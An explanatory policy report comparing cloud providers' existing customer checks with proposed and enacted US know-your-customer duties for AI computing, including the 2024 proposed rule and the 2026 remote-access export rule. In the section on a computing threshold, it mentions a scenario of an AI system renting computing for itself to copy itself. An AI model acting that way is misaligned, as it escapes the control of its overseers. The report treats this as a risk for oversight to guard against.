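# Cloud customer checks today and the know-your-customer duties proposed for AI computing

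## What is being compared

Know your customer (KYC) is a duty, taken from banking, to establish who a customer is and what risk the customer poses. Since 2021 the US government has proposed several versions of it for cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. Since 2023 Microsoft and independent researchers have proposed versions for customers who train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Cloud companies already ask customers for some identifying details, mostly to get paid, stop fraud and obey sanctions law. This report compares what cloud companies do now with what each proposal would add, and the result differs by duty.

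### Rented computing

The proposals mostly concern infrastructure as a service (IaaS), a kind of cloud service in which customers rent processing, storage or networking and run software of their own choice on it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, says in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) that IaaS appeals to customers because they can run software and store data on servers without taking on the direct costs of maintaining and operating them.

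IaaS differs from software as a service in that customers choose what software to run instead of using a finished program such as an email system. Platform as a service sits in between: the provider supplies the operating environment and the customer adds an application. According to SC Media's *Last-minute Trump order adds new security regulation to cloud providers*, the legal test is whether users can run software that is "not predefined". The boundaries are unclear, and *US Infrastructure as a Service Providers*, a note by the law firm Steptoe on the first of the government texts, warned that the definition could also cover information technology companies that are not cloud providers.

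That freedom also makes the banking comparison imperfect. A bank handles every payment its customer makes, while an IaaS provider can see that a customer has a thousand chips running at full capacity, but not necessarily what they are computing.

In a training run, an AI model learns from data using computing power. A large run can occupy thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months, and a developer might rent them to save money. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip costs $30,000 to buy and $2.50 an hour to rent. Ten thousand chips then cost $300 million to buy, but only $54 million to rent for a 90-day run. Buying becomes cheaper only after about sixteen months of continuous use, or longer if electricity, a building and staff are included. Renting also lets the developer avoid waiting for chips and a grid connection.

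A company that trains models all year may do better to own its chips, and a duty on IaaS providers does not apply to companies that use their own chips. This limits every proposal here that works through the cloud provider.

Some customers have another reason to rent. US export law requires a license to ship advanced AI chips to companies with headquarters in China, wherever the chips are going. Renting time on the same chips in a third country offered a way around that, and closing it is the stated purpose of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the term that US agencies now use for AI, under a presidential order.)

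### What a bank does

Bank KYC has five parts, and the example of a furniture importer opening an account at a US bank shows all of them. One founder owns 60 percent of the importer, a second founder owns 10 percent, and an investor's holding company owns the remaining 30 percent.

1. Collecting details. The bank asks for the company's legal name, address and tax number.
2. Verifying them. It looks the company up in the state's register, or asks for the certificate that the state issued when the founders set it up.
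3. Finding the owners. Under a US Treasury rule of 2016, the bank looks for each individual who owns at least 25 percent, plus one person who runs the company. The first founder qualifies. The bank also has to look through the holding company, where it finds that one woman owns all of it and therefore 30 percent of the importer. The second founder comes in only if he is the one in charge.
4. Monitoring. The bank expects regular payments to furniture factories. Large cash deposits from a business that sells only by bank transfer would prompt questions.
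5. Reporting. If the answers do not satisfy the bank, it files a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), and it may not tell the importer that it has done so.

The difference between the first two steps, collection and verification, matters a good deal for cloud companies. A company collects a detail by asking the customer for it, then verifies it by checking it against evidence. If a web form accepts any name and address, the company has collected those details without verifying them.

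The cloud proposals draw on some parts of this list more than others, and they use its terms loosely. In the 2024 document, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats a "know-your-customer program" and a customer identification program (CIP) as the same thing. A CIP is a provider's written procedures for collecting, verifying and storing customers' identifying details. In banking, a CIP covers only the first two steps on the list. A cloud company could therefore run a complete CIP without monitoring how customers use its servers.

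The bank rules that serve as a model are also changing. According to the government's list of rules awaiting White House review, *Executive Order Review Search Results*, FinCEN submitted a rule on banks' anti-money-laundering programs on November 18, 2026, and three banking regulators submitted companion rules a week later. Anyone who wants cloud companies to follow the bank rules will have to specify which version.

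### The texts in order

Five of the seven texts come from the US government, and only the last of them puts duties on companies today.

- January 19, 2021: Executive Order 13984. On his last full day in office President Trump told the Secretary of Commerce to propose rules under which US IaaS providers would verify the identity of their foreign customers.
- September 24, 2021: Commerce's request for comment. The Department of Commerce (2021) asked the public how to write such rules, and gave it until October 25 to answer. Twenty-one comments came in.
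- May 2023: Microsoft's blueprint, *Governing AI*. The company, itself one of the largest cloud providers, proposed KYC duties for those who supply computing power to developers of highly capable AI.
- October 2023: a paper by the researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim. They proposed a KYC scheme for computing providers, limited to customers who use AI computing on the largest scale.
- October 30, 2023: Executive Order 14110. President Biden's broad order on AI told Commerce to add reports on foreign customers' large training runs, and identity checks by foreign resellers, who are non-US persons with an account at a US provider who sell the service on.
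- January 29, 2024: the 2024 proposed rule. Commerce combined both orders in one draft regulation and took comments on it until April 29.
- November 19, 2026: the 2026 remote-access rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) imposed export-license requirements on data centers abroad that supply large amounts of advanced computing to companies with headquarters in China and certain other places.

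The first order, issued in January 2021, gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules. Commerce missed that July deadline, requested comment two months later, and took three years to propose the rules. That first order and the request for comment were about hacking. AI training entered the government's texts only with the order of October 2023, before the proposal came out.

### Legal position in December 2026

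Executive Order 13984 is still in force. It is based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president certain economic powers while a declared emergency lasts. The emergency behind the order dates from April 2015 and concerns cyberattacks from abroad. The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2026) extended it for another year from April 1, 2026. The notice lists Order 13984 among the steps taken under the emergency and marks only Order 14110 as revoked.

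The order itself imposes no duties on cloud companies. It required Commerce to propose regulations, which Commerce did in 2024, but a proposed regulation is not binding until the agency issues it in final form.

The proposed rule has not been made final. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed and not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The later evidence is only that the proposal is missing from lists of current rules and priorities. As of December 4, 2026, it was not among the 187 entries on the White House review list, through which a significant rule normally passes before it is final. *Tariffs, Trade Remedies, Export Controls Among Rules on DOC Docket*, by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, sorts the trade-related rules on Commerce's 2026 agenda and does not include the IaaS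 proposal among the short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn rules. The closest entry is a long-term plan for a rule on "certain transactions involving data centers". The Department of Commerce's *Statement of Regulatory and Deregulatory Priorities* for the 2026 fiscal year lists three important actions for the bureau, on AI chip exports, copper tariffs and drones.

An absence from a list is weaker evidence than a withdrawal notice, and the law firm's summary covers only rules that affect trade, but the lists agree. Most likely, Commerce has neither finalized nor formally withdrawn the 2024 proposed rule and is not working on it. The rule remains the most detailed plan for cloud KYC that the US government has published, so it is worth going through duty by duty.

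The AI reporting part of the proposal now has a weaker legal basis than the rest. Commerce had based the proposed training reports solely on Order 14110, which President Trump revoked on January 20, 2025. Order 13984 contains no instruction about AI training. The revocation left the text of the published proposal unchanged, but it removed the instruction to collect the reports and, very probably, the authority to demand them, because the emergency statute gives its powers to the president, who delegates them to departments by order. To revive the reports, Commerce would need a new order or a different statute.

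The customer identification duties do not have this problem, because they rest on Order 13984. The legal basis for reseller checks is less certain. The explicit instruction that providers make foreign resellers check identities came from the revoked order, but Order 13984 also calls for procedures to verify any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee" of the service. Commerce could try to base reseller checks on those words, though it is unclear whether a court would accept that.

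The 2026 remote-access rule amends the export-control regulations and is not based on either order. It is an interim final rule, so it took effect at once while the agency still accepts comments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a law firm's client alert, gives the comment deadline as January 19, 2027. Data centers that already supplied the companies in question have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a license, or they "face future export restrictions". The alert also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of rentals before November 2026 contestable.

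### Two aims under one name

The proposals mix two purposes, and a check that serves one of them can be nearly useless for the other.

The older aim is to stop hackers who rent servers. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2024, foreign hackers have used US cloud services to steal trade secrets and personal data, to spy, and to target critical infrastructure such as power and water systems. They then move quickly to new rented servers, sometimes through a reseller that keeps no record of who they are. An investigator with a court order then finds a closed account and no name. Such a hacker may need only a cheap server for a few days and looks much like any other small customer, so a provider has to check almost everyone's identity documents to catch them this way.

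The newer aim is to oversee AI development. Officials want to know who is training very capable models and, in some cases, to stop them. Only a few customers buy enough computing to do this. A customer who wants $54 million worth of chip time will usually negotiate a contract with the provider's sales staff, who would probably detect a made-up name. Someone hiding their identity is more likely to buy through a real company with genuine papers and a hidden owner. For this purpose, ownership and the amount of computing therefore matter more than a passport scan, and a provider doesn't need to check its small customers.

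Some of those who answered Commerce in 2021 objected that malicious actors are savvy enough to get around identity rules. The objection is serious for the first aim, because a hacker who can break into a company network can probably also get a stolen identity document, and loses little if the provider closes the account. It is weaker for the second aim, because a developer halfway through a long training run has a lot to lose if discovered.

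Officially, the 2024 proposed rule had only the first aim. Its reports would have covered models with capabilities "that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity", which presents AI oversight as part of the fight against hacking. But whether a model had to be reported would have depended on technical conditions defined by the Secretary of Commerce, whatever the customer's intentions. A foreign university or drug company whose model met the conditions would have been reported just as a spy agency would.

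Microsoft's blueprint, the paper by Egan and Heim, and the 2026 remote-access rule all have AI oversight as an explicit aim. The rule restricts certain companies' access to computing, which the 2024 reports would only have described. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies the restriction on the grounds that advanced models could help a rival's armed forces and intelligence services with weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

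### Routine, selective, new

To show how far each proposed duty departs from present practice, this report calls a check routine if providers already make it for nearly all customers, selective if they make it for some, and new if it is not part of ordinary practice. For example, asking for an email address and a payment method is routine. Commenters told Commerce in 2021 that providers normally require both, though they collect no uniform set of details beyond that.

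A duty can get one rating for collection and another for verification. For example, a provider might ask every business for its legal name but look the name up in a company register only when the business wants to pay by monthly invoice. Its collection is then routine and its verification selective.

The verdicts describe what companies do, whether or not the law requires it. A provider can drop a voluntary check as soon as it starts to reduce sales. Even a routine check adds costs once it becomes a legal duty, because the provider then needs written procedures, records to show an inspector, and a way to deal with customers who refuse. A duty that is new to providers may cost little if it only requires a short form about a handful of customers a year.

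Selective checks need the most care. The provider in the example chose whom to verify by credit risk, which makes sense for a business that wants to be paid. But this method misses a hacker who pays up front with a stolen credit card, as well as a well-funded AI developer that pays up front and hides its parent company.

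## What cloud providers already check

The three largest cloud providers, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, take on customers in two ways. A self-service customer opens an account online with a payment card and can usually start a server the same day. A large company more often deals with the provider's sales staff, signs a negotiated contract and pays a monthly invoice. Providers learn much more about the companies they invoice, mainly because invoicing a customer means extending it credit.

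### Opening an account with a card

In May 2026, AWS asked new customers for an email address, contact details, a payment method, a billing address and a phone number. Activation typically took minutes but could take up to a day. By August, AWS had more than one sign-up option, and the others may require different information.

Microsoft's *Troubleshoot issues when you sign up for a new account* lists nearly the same details: country, name, email address, phone number and card. Google Cloud keeps a payments profile with the customer's name, address, payment method and, where the law requires it, tax number. None of the three companies lists a passport or certificate of incorporation among its ordinary requirements, although AWS requires documents in India.

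Providers test some of these details. The email test is the weakest because anyone can create an address under any name. According to draft documentation from AWS (2025), customers must be able to receive messages at the address, and AWS verifies this before allowing certain tasks.

For the phone test, AWS and Microsoft send a code by text message or automated call, and the customer types it in. Microsoft refuses internet-telephony numbers, which people can get cheaply and in bulk. A correct code shows that the person signing up had access to that phone for a few minutes, but it doesn't identify them, because people in countries such as the United States can buy a prepaid phone without showing identification. Microsoft also doesn't store the number as a contact number for the account, so it may be missing if an investigator later asks for the customer's contact details.

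To test a card, the provider asks its issuer to authorize a very small payment, and the issuer answers whether the card is valid. Google places a temporary hold of between zero and one dollar. Google Cloud tells customers that their name, billing address and contact details must exactly match what the issuer has on file. Microsoft wants the billing address to match the bank's records and be in the country the customer has chosen. Microsoft refuses prepaid and virtual cards, and Google warns that it may refuse them too.

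Checking a new customer's details against the bank's is as close as ordinary sign-up comes to verifying a name. The cloud provider relies on the bank having established who its customer was when it opened the account. It can't rely on this with prepaid cards, because shops sell them for cash. Providers also have a commercial reason to refuse prepaid cards, since the customer can run up a bill larger than the balance. Even with an ordinary card, a match shows only that the customer knows the cardholder's details. Someone who borrows a friend's card and knows the friend's address would pass, as would a thief with a complete set of stolen card data.

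Google also analyzes signals from the customer's network and browser. When a sign-up fails, it advises the person to turn off any virtual private network, a service that hides where a user is connecting from. Of the sign-up checks the three companies describe, this signal analysis comes closest to catching a customer who is disguising their location. Google doesn't publish which signals it uses or how it weighs them.

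Microsoft says its phone and card checks are meant to confirm that account holders are "real people and not bots", a description that also fits a hacker using a false name. Cloud providers routinely collect a customer's name, address, email address and card details, and verify the card, but they don't routinely verify that the customer is the person named on the account.

New accounts also come with limits on what they can use. Google's free trial gives a new customer $300 to spend over 90 days. During the trial, the customer cannot add graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used for most AI training, or request a higher quota, the cap on how much of a resource an account may use. Microsoft also requires free users to upgrade to a paid account before it raises their quotas. Upgrading at Google takes a click and a confirmation, and the instructions list no further identity check. But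 a customer who wants a lot of computing must still request a higher quota, which gives the provider a chance to find out more about them.

### When providers ask for documents

Google asks self-service customers for documents only "on rare occasions", after suspicious activity in a billing account. The account's owner or administrator may then have to send a government-issued photo ID and a card or bank statement, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*. Google uses these to confirm that the customer is entitled to use the card. The account keeps running during the check, but Google may suspend it if the customer misses the deadline. Google deletes the documents after 90 days, according to its *Verify payment information to continue*.

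AWS has a similar practice but publishes less about it. A customer whose account is suspended may have to provide more information before AWS reviews the case, according to AWS's *My account is suspended, and I want to regain access*. In *Suspended AWS Account*, a post on AWS's public question forum, a customer reports uploading a government ID and proof of the payment method at AWS's request on May 29, 2026.

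Another post, *AWS account verification keeps getting rejected*, is by a customer who lives outside the United States and runs a US limited liability company. The customer sent AWS the company's founding papers, a tax-number letter, a bank statement and a US tax form for foreigners, but AWS kept rejecting them without saying why. Officials worry about foreign owners behind US companies, but the post doesn't indicate whether that was AWS's concern.

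These posts are decent evidence that AWS sometimes demands identity and company documents, but they don't show how often, because people write them when something has gone wrong.

Microsoft's *Azure free account terms & conditions* allows the company to "occasionally contact you regarding your use" of Azure, and the customer must then supply reasonable documentation. This is closer to what AI oversight needs than a photo ID, because it concerns what the customer is doing with the servers. But the clause doesn't require Microsoft to ask, and Microsoft may hardly ever do so. Companies write broad rights into their terms so that they can act in rare cases without a dispute.

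Document checks on self-service customers are therefore selective. Where the provider states a trigger, it is usually a doubt about payment.

### Customers who pay by invoice

A company that asks to pay by invoice faces more checks. Microsoft's *Pay for your Azure subscription by wire transfer* requires at least six months as a customer, no unpaid bills and spending above a level that varies by location. The company then gives its registered name and address, tax number, year of founding, website and a contact in its finance department. It also uploads a document that shows its name and address, such as a certificate of incorporation, and the details on the Azure account should match.

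Microsoft first runs a baseline verification and an automated credit check. If the automated check is inconclusive, Microsoft does a manual review, which takes up to seven business days. If a customer needs a lot of credit, Microsoft may ask for audited accounts, a security deposit or a standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay if the customer does not.

For these customers, Microsoft takes roughly the first two steps of a bank's KYC process. It collects the company's legal name and address and verifies them against an official document. Its listed requirements don't include the third step, identifying the individuals who own the company. A credit check assesses only whether the company can pay, so a subsidiary with a rich parent in an embargoed country might easily pass.

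To qualify for monthly invoices from Google Cloud, a customer must have been a registered business for at least a year and have expected spending of at least $40,000 a year, among other conditions. That spending is low for AI training. At the illustrative price of $2.50 per chip-hour used earlier, $40,000 would rent fewer than two chips for a year.

Ten thousand chips at that price cost $600,000 a day, more than almost any payment card would cover, which is one reason buyers on this scale usually negotiate a contract. The buyer also needs the chips in one place, with fast connections between them, for a fixed period, and a provider will seldom keep that much equipment idle. The provider wants a commitment before it reserves the chips, and the buyer wants a discount in return. Lawyers and credit staff on both sides get involved. As a result, a provider normally knows the legal name of a customer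 that rents thousands of chips and has dealt with its employees, although none of this was set up to identify AI developers.

A buyer can get around these checks by going through a reseller, or by spreading smaller purchases over several accounts and providers, which slows training somewhat.

The published process also leaves out many of the customers that matter most here. Microsoft tells companies that signed up through one of its representatives that they have invoicing by default and can skip the steps above. Microsoft presumably checks these customers at least as carefully, because it has more money at stake, but not through a published process.

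Sanctions law forbids US companies from dealing with people and firms on the Treasury's sanctions list, whether they are card customers or contract customers and however small the sale. A company can owe a penalty even if it didn't know who the buyer was, so providers have a strong reason to compare customers' names with the list. This comparison can miss a listed person who gives a false name, because card customers type in their own names and providers at most check them against the card.

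Even a large company's screening can fail. In April 2023 Microsoft agreed to pay the Treasury about $3 million over sales of software and services between 2012 and 2019, many of them to sanctioned Russian companies or people in Crimea. Some sales went through resellers, and Microsoft lacked full information about the final customers. The Treasury also found that the screening had missed names in Russian and Chinese script, and companies that were owned by sanctioned firms but not on the sanctions list themselves. Microsoft has since changed its procedures. The case is old and mostly about software licenses, but it includes a government agency's findings on how a provider's checks worked in practice, which help pages don't.

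Microsoft runs fuller checks on its business partners, including companies that resell its cloud services. According to Microsoft's *Verify your account information when you enroll in a new Partner Center program*, the company compares a partner's name and address with a state register or a commercial company database. It confirms that the contact person works for the partner and, in one program, has outside specialists verify at least one user's identity, if necessary against a government ID. Some partners also get a background check. Verification usually takes three to five business days. Microsoft could in principle use the same register checks on more of its customers.

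### What Commerce found out

In 2021, Commerce requested comment on how IaaS providers verified their customers' identity and what new rules would cost them. The Bureau of Industry and Security recorded that, as mentioned, an email address and a payment method are the norm, but there is no uniform set of data. It also recorded that most commenters expected any new requirement to be a burden.

The finding on current practice is less well supported than it appears. Many of the commenters had a stake in the result, and there are no figures for how many providers ask for each piece of information. The finding is consistent with the sign-up procedures of the three largest companies, which require both details and more. Checks probably vary mostly among smaller providers, whose practice is harder to observe.

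By 2024 Commerce believed that many providers already collected the minimum details it was proposing to require, such as a name, an address and a means of payment. It acknowledged that the rule would impose compliance costs on "at least some" of them. Its belief seems about right for AWS, Azure and Google Cloud, but it covers only the collection of these details, not their verification. A card match and a phone code are much weaker proof of identity than an identity document.

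The industry's own accounts do not settle what cloud providers already check. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), whose members are mostly small and medium-sized companies such as web hosts and data centers, complained that Commerce had too little information about the IaaS market and how identification programs would work in it. The complaint is fair, though the coalition's own members hold much of the missing information.

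CCIA, a trade association whose members include major cloud providers, told Commerce in April 2024 that leading providers already follow best practices for detecting abuse. It named two, "abuse reporting workflows and blackbox monitoring", but gave no numbers. CCIA also argued that a provider could tell foreign customers from American ones only by verifying everyone's identity. If that is correct, its members do not now reliably know which of their customers are foreign. CCIA had reason to stress the difficulty of identifying foreign customers, but it would gain little by making its members look less informed than they are.

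Providers have a decent reason to keep the details of their checks secret, since fraudsters could use a published list of fraud signals to avoid detection. But the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to know how strict the checks are. A provider may do much more than its help pages describe, for instance by buying data on suspicious phone numbers, or it may apply the published rules loosely when business is slow.

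An outside test would have to measure results. A tester working with the provider's permission could open several hundred accounts with false names, borrowed cards and newly formed companies, and count how many were approved and how much computing each could rent. An auditor could instead draw a sample of existing accounts and try to establish who is behind them. SOC 2 reports, the security audits that cloud companies commonly commission, examine how well a company protects the data and systems in its care, so a provider could pass one while knowing very little about who its customers are.

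### India's 2022 directions

Indian law already requires much of what US providers do only selectively. On April 28, 2022, the government's Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) issued directions under the Information Technology Act. The Indian cloud company E2E Networks tells its customers that the directions cover data centers, cloud providers, companies that rent out virtual servers and providers of virtual private networks.

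These companies must keep validated names, addresses and contact numbers for their customers. They must also record the dates of service, the IP addresses each customer used, why the customer hired the service and the customer's ownership structure. They must keep these records for at least five years after the customer leaves, whereas Google keeps identity documents for only 90 days.

To comply in India, for example, AWS checks an official document from each customer with an Indian contact or billing address, according to its *Manage accounts in India*. The customer chooses the document, which can be a tax card, voter card or driving license for a personal account, or a tax card or certificate of incorporation for a business. AWS checks that the document's number is valid and that the name on it matches the name on the account. A customer who fails cannot use AWS services, and one who later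 changes a name or address may have to repeat the check.

The customer also selects a main purpose for the account and a type of ownership. A company names one key manager, but AWS does not ask it to list its owners. AWS says it validates the document number and the name, but does not mention checking the stated purpose.

E2E Networks uses a faster method for Indian customers. According to E2E Networks' *Customer validation*, the customer enters their Aadhaar number, India's national identity number, and a government document service called DigiLocker sends a one-time code to the mobile phone linked to it. AWS and Azure also check phones, but here the government has already linked the phone to a named person, so entering the correct code is evidence of identity. E2E requires this check before the account can create anything.

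AWS verifies identity before it opens an account in India, so it is hard to argue that a large cloud company cannot do this. It is less clear how much it would cost elsewhere. Indian providers can check a number against official databases, but a US provider that had to verify foreign customers would receive documents from almost every country, and many countries don't offer a way to check them like this. AWS also decides whether to apply the Indian check based on the address the customer gives, so someone in India with a foreign address and a foreign card might never have to go through it.

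## Which customers would have to be checked

India's directions cover all of a cloud provider's customers, however small. The American plans are narrower, and each uses a different criterion. Microsoft's blueprint selects customers mainly by what they do with AI, and the researchers' scheme of October 2023 selects them by how much computing they use. The 2024 proposed rule would have depended on whether the customer was foreign. The 2026 remote-access rule depends on where the customer's ultimate parent, the company at the top of its corporate group, has its headquarters.

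### Microsoft's blueprint

In *Governing AI*, Microsoft's president splits the banks' know-your-customer principle into three duties, each assigned to a different party: to know one's cloud, one's customers and one's content (Smith, 2023).

Developers of certain powerful AI models would have to know the cloud, meaning the data centers on which they build and run those models, so here the customer would check the supplier. Under Smith's plan for critical infrastructure, an AI system that controlled an electrical grid, for example, could run only in a licensed AI data center, so its developer would presumably need to know whether the data center had the license. The system's operator would have to build in a "safety brake", and the data center would provide a second one in case the first failed.

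The company that deals directly with a customer has a duty to know that customer, at least where the use is sensitive. Suppose a hospital buys a diagnostic tool from a software firm, which built it on another company's AI model and runs it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The software firm would check the hospital, and Microsoft would check only its own customer, the software firm. This is sensible because the company that signs the contract is the one that can ask questions. But the cloud provider then depends on other companies to check everyone beyond its own customers.

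Knowing the content means labeling AI-generated video and audio so the public can recognize it. This labeling has little to do with renting out computers.

Smith also wants a new government agency to license the most capable models, and wants obligations for companies that provide the infrastructure for building and running them. Smith's foreword setting out the plan doesn't define a powerful model or a sensitive use, so a cloud provider could not tell from it which customers to check.

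Selecting customers for checks by how they use the service would also be new. Microsoft's terms let it ask some customers what they are doing with Azure, but an IaaS provider normally can't see this for itself. Microsoft also has an interest in licensing data centers, because a license would cost a company of its size little compared with what it would cost a small competitor. The license conditions therefore deserve close scrutiny, though Microsoft's interest isn't a reason to reject the idea.

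### A threshold for computing

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) propose checking only customers who use more than a certain amount of AI computing, which would exempt nearly all customers. They measure this amount in total operations, meaning the individual calculations that a customer's chips carry out. Providers bill by the chip-hour, which can be converted into operations.

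An Nvidia H100, a chip that many developers have used for training, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the 16-bit precision commonly used in training. If the customer in the earlier example rented 10,000 H100s for 90 days, they could perform at most about 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so if they reach 40 percent of full speed, the total is about 3 × 10²⁵. The provider knows the chip-hours exactly but has to estimate the percentage, so its total could easily be wrong by a factor of two. That is accurate enough to distinguish a frontier developer from a drug company, but not to settle a borderline case.

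Egan and Heim want a threshold that moves. The government would reassess it periodically with the industry, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. They describe four jobs for the government:

1. Set the threshold high enough to spare developers who are not working on frontier models.
2. Tell providers what information to gather, how to detect fraud, what records to keep and whom to report. Providers would report customers that match "high-risk" profiles written by the government.
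3. Build a team in the Commerce Department that can design the scheme with the industry, run it and enforce it.
4. Persuade other countries to adopt the same scheme, since customers could otherwise go to a foreign provider.

The government could also order providers to refuse a customer. The paper suggests barring companies on the Entity List, the US list of foreign parties under special export restrictions, from buying computing above the threshold.

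The scheme covers American customers too, because it is meant to address the risks from dangerous models as well as concerns about China. It leaves open whether the checks should extend to companies that train models on their own chips. A footnote raises the possibility of an AI system renting computing for itself, perhaps to make copies of itself. Under the scheme, providers should make sure that whoever is renting is a legitimate legal entity.

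Total operations add up over weeks, so a customer who starts from zero crosses the threshold only when the model is nearly finished. A provider would need to check the customer earlier, for example when the customer signs a contract large enough to cross the threshold. A customer could also split its work among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Egan and Heim recognize this problem and want providers to cooperate with each other and with the government. They also ask for official guidance on what providers may share without breaking antitrust law.

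Even so, this would be the easiest of the four plans for cloud companies to carry out. They already meter customers' use to bill them, and customers above a high threshold would mostly be ones that already negotiate contracts and pay by invoice.

The paper also argues against a simpler policy, a blanket ban like the one in a July 2023 congressional bill to bar anyone in China or Macau from using export-controlled chips remotely. Egan and Heim thought a ban would reduce US cloud companies' market share and push China toward its own chips or other suppliers. They also thought renting out chips gave the United States more control than exporting them. The United States can neither recover a chip that has reached China nor control its use, whereas a cloud provider can see how much a customer is using and end the customer's access at any time. This argument is good as long as the provider is American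 or follows the US government's instructions, but it is weaker for a data center in a third country whose owner would rather keep the customer.

### Every foreign account

The 2024 proposed rule set no threshold for the identification duties, which applied to any foreign person who opened an account with a US IaaS provider, whether to rent ten thousand chips or a server costing five dollars a month. The rule's definition of IaaS expressly included free trials.

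It also covered services that few people would call rented computers. These included content delivery networks, which keep copies of a website on servers around the world so that pages load faster, proxy services, which pass on a user's internet traffic and can hide where it comes from, and services that translate a website's name into its numerical address. Commerce excluded services that only register domain names, because they provide no computing resources.

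The proposal's broad coverage makes sense for catching hackers, who can use a free trial to launch an attack and a proxy service to conceal it. It is close to useless for overseeing AI, because nobody can train a large model on a content delivery network and Google does not let free-trial customers add GPUs. If AI had been the only concern, Commerce could have left out nearly all the accounts its proposal covered.

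CCIA argues that providers would have to verify every customer to find the foreign ones, so limiting the duties to foreigners might save little work. The argument is mostly right, although a provider could use a light check for customers who appear American and require documents only from the rest. Providers routinely collect a customer's country by asking for a billing address, but verifying whether the customer is American or foreign would be new for most customers who pay by card.

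The duties would also have depended on whether the provider was a US person. Order 13984 defines a US person by citizenship, permanent residence, incorporation or location in the United States, and includes the foreign branches of American companies. A Malaysian company with a data center in Malaysia is outside the definition even if the data center uses American chips.

### Why export law did not cover renting

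Export officials came to worry most about those Malaysian data centers, because companies with a Chinese parent could rent chips there that they needed a license to buy. In guidance issued on May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that this license requirement was older than the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing plan from the last days of the Biden administration that the government never enforced.

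The gap came from how export law defines an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert by the law firm Wiley, traces it to January 2009, when the bureau gave an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through a grid or cloud service is not subject to the export regulations. The bureau reaffirmed that position in 2014. When an engineer in Beijing logs in to a server in Malaysia, the chip stays where it is and only data and results cross the border. The bureau applied similar logic to software, so a company could let foreigners use a program on a US server without exporting it, provided they could not download it and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

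This reading was reasonable in 2009, when people used the cloud to run business software and nobody trained billion-dollar models on it. It became awkward once the government wanted to keep China from using the chips as well as from possessing them. The 2026 remote-access rule narrows the old position but still doesn't treat the engineer's login as an export. It controls the shipment of the chip, and whether a license is needed depends on whom the data center will serve.

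### The license under the 2026 remote-access rule

A company that exports advanced chips from the United States, or moves them between or within foreign countries, now has to consider the customers of the data center receiving them. It needs a license if it has "knowledge" that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing to an entity that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is the US export-control list of arms-embargoed countries, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

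Under the export regulations, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, and officials may infer knowledge from a person's deliberate failure to ask, so a chip seller can't protect itself by staying ignorant. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects chip exporters and data centers to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, which is in effect a KYC duty. The seller might have a list of planned tenants and a signed promise, but only the data center operator knows who is using the machines a year later.

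For that reason the rule also covers later changes of use. Suppose a data center in Thailand buys 5,000 H100s to serve a local bank, and two years later the bank leaves and a Chinese game company wants to take over 1,000 of them. The operator needs a license before it makes the change, even though no chips move. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company that holds the chips had no part in the original export. An operator therefore has to keep checking its customers. If a Chinese group bought one of its large customers, that customer would have a new ultimate parent, and the operator would very likely need a license.

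An operator also can't avoid the rule by buying servers that a foreign company assembled. Export law often exempts foreign products with a small share of US content, but Morrison Foerster explains that this exemption doesn't apply here, so the license requirement still covers foreign-made machines that contain a US chip.

The bureau will decide rental applications case by case, which is more lenient than its treatment of purchases. In January 2026 it kept a presumption of denial for chips going to companies outside China that have Chinese parents, meaning it will refuse an application unless the applicant persuades it otherwise. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could therefore have a better chance of renting a cluster than of buying one. Egan and Heim would probably support this approach, since the government can attach conditions to a rental and end it later. But the bureau has given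 little indication of what would lead it to approve an application.

Data centers that already served such customers must obtain the license, not just apply for it, by the 90-day deadline of February 17, 2027. The threatened export restrictions would do more harm to operators that plan to buy the next generation of Nvidia chips, as nearly all large operators do, than to those that plan to run their current machines until they wear out.

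The rule doesn't apply to "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user. The bureau says online shops and social media companies using them don't pose the same threat. The exemption could be large, because Chinese internet companies run huge recommender systems for customers abroad. It is also hard to police, because recommender systems run on the same chips as language models, and an operator that sees only how busy the chips are can't easily tell which kind a customer is training. The operator may have to rely mostly on what the customer tells it.

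The rule goes further in five countries that the bureau considers to have a higher risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Exporters need a license to send advanced chips there, whoever the data center's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly. Checks in these countries therefore start with who owns the data center and then turn to who rents from it.

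### The limit in chips

A "significant volume" means more than 12,000,000 in aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the export-control measure of a chip's capacity. A chip's TPP is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800, and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s.

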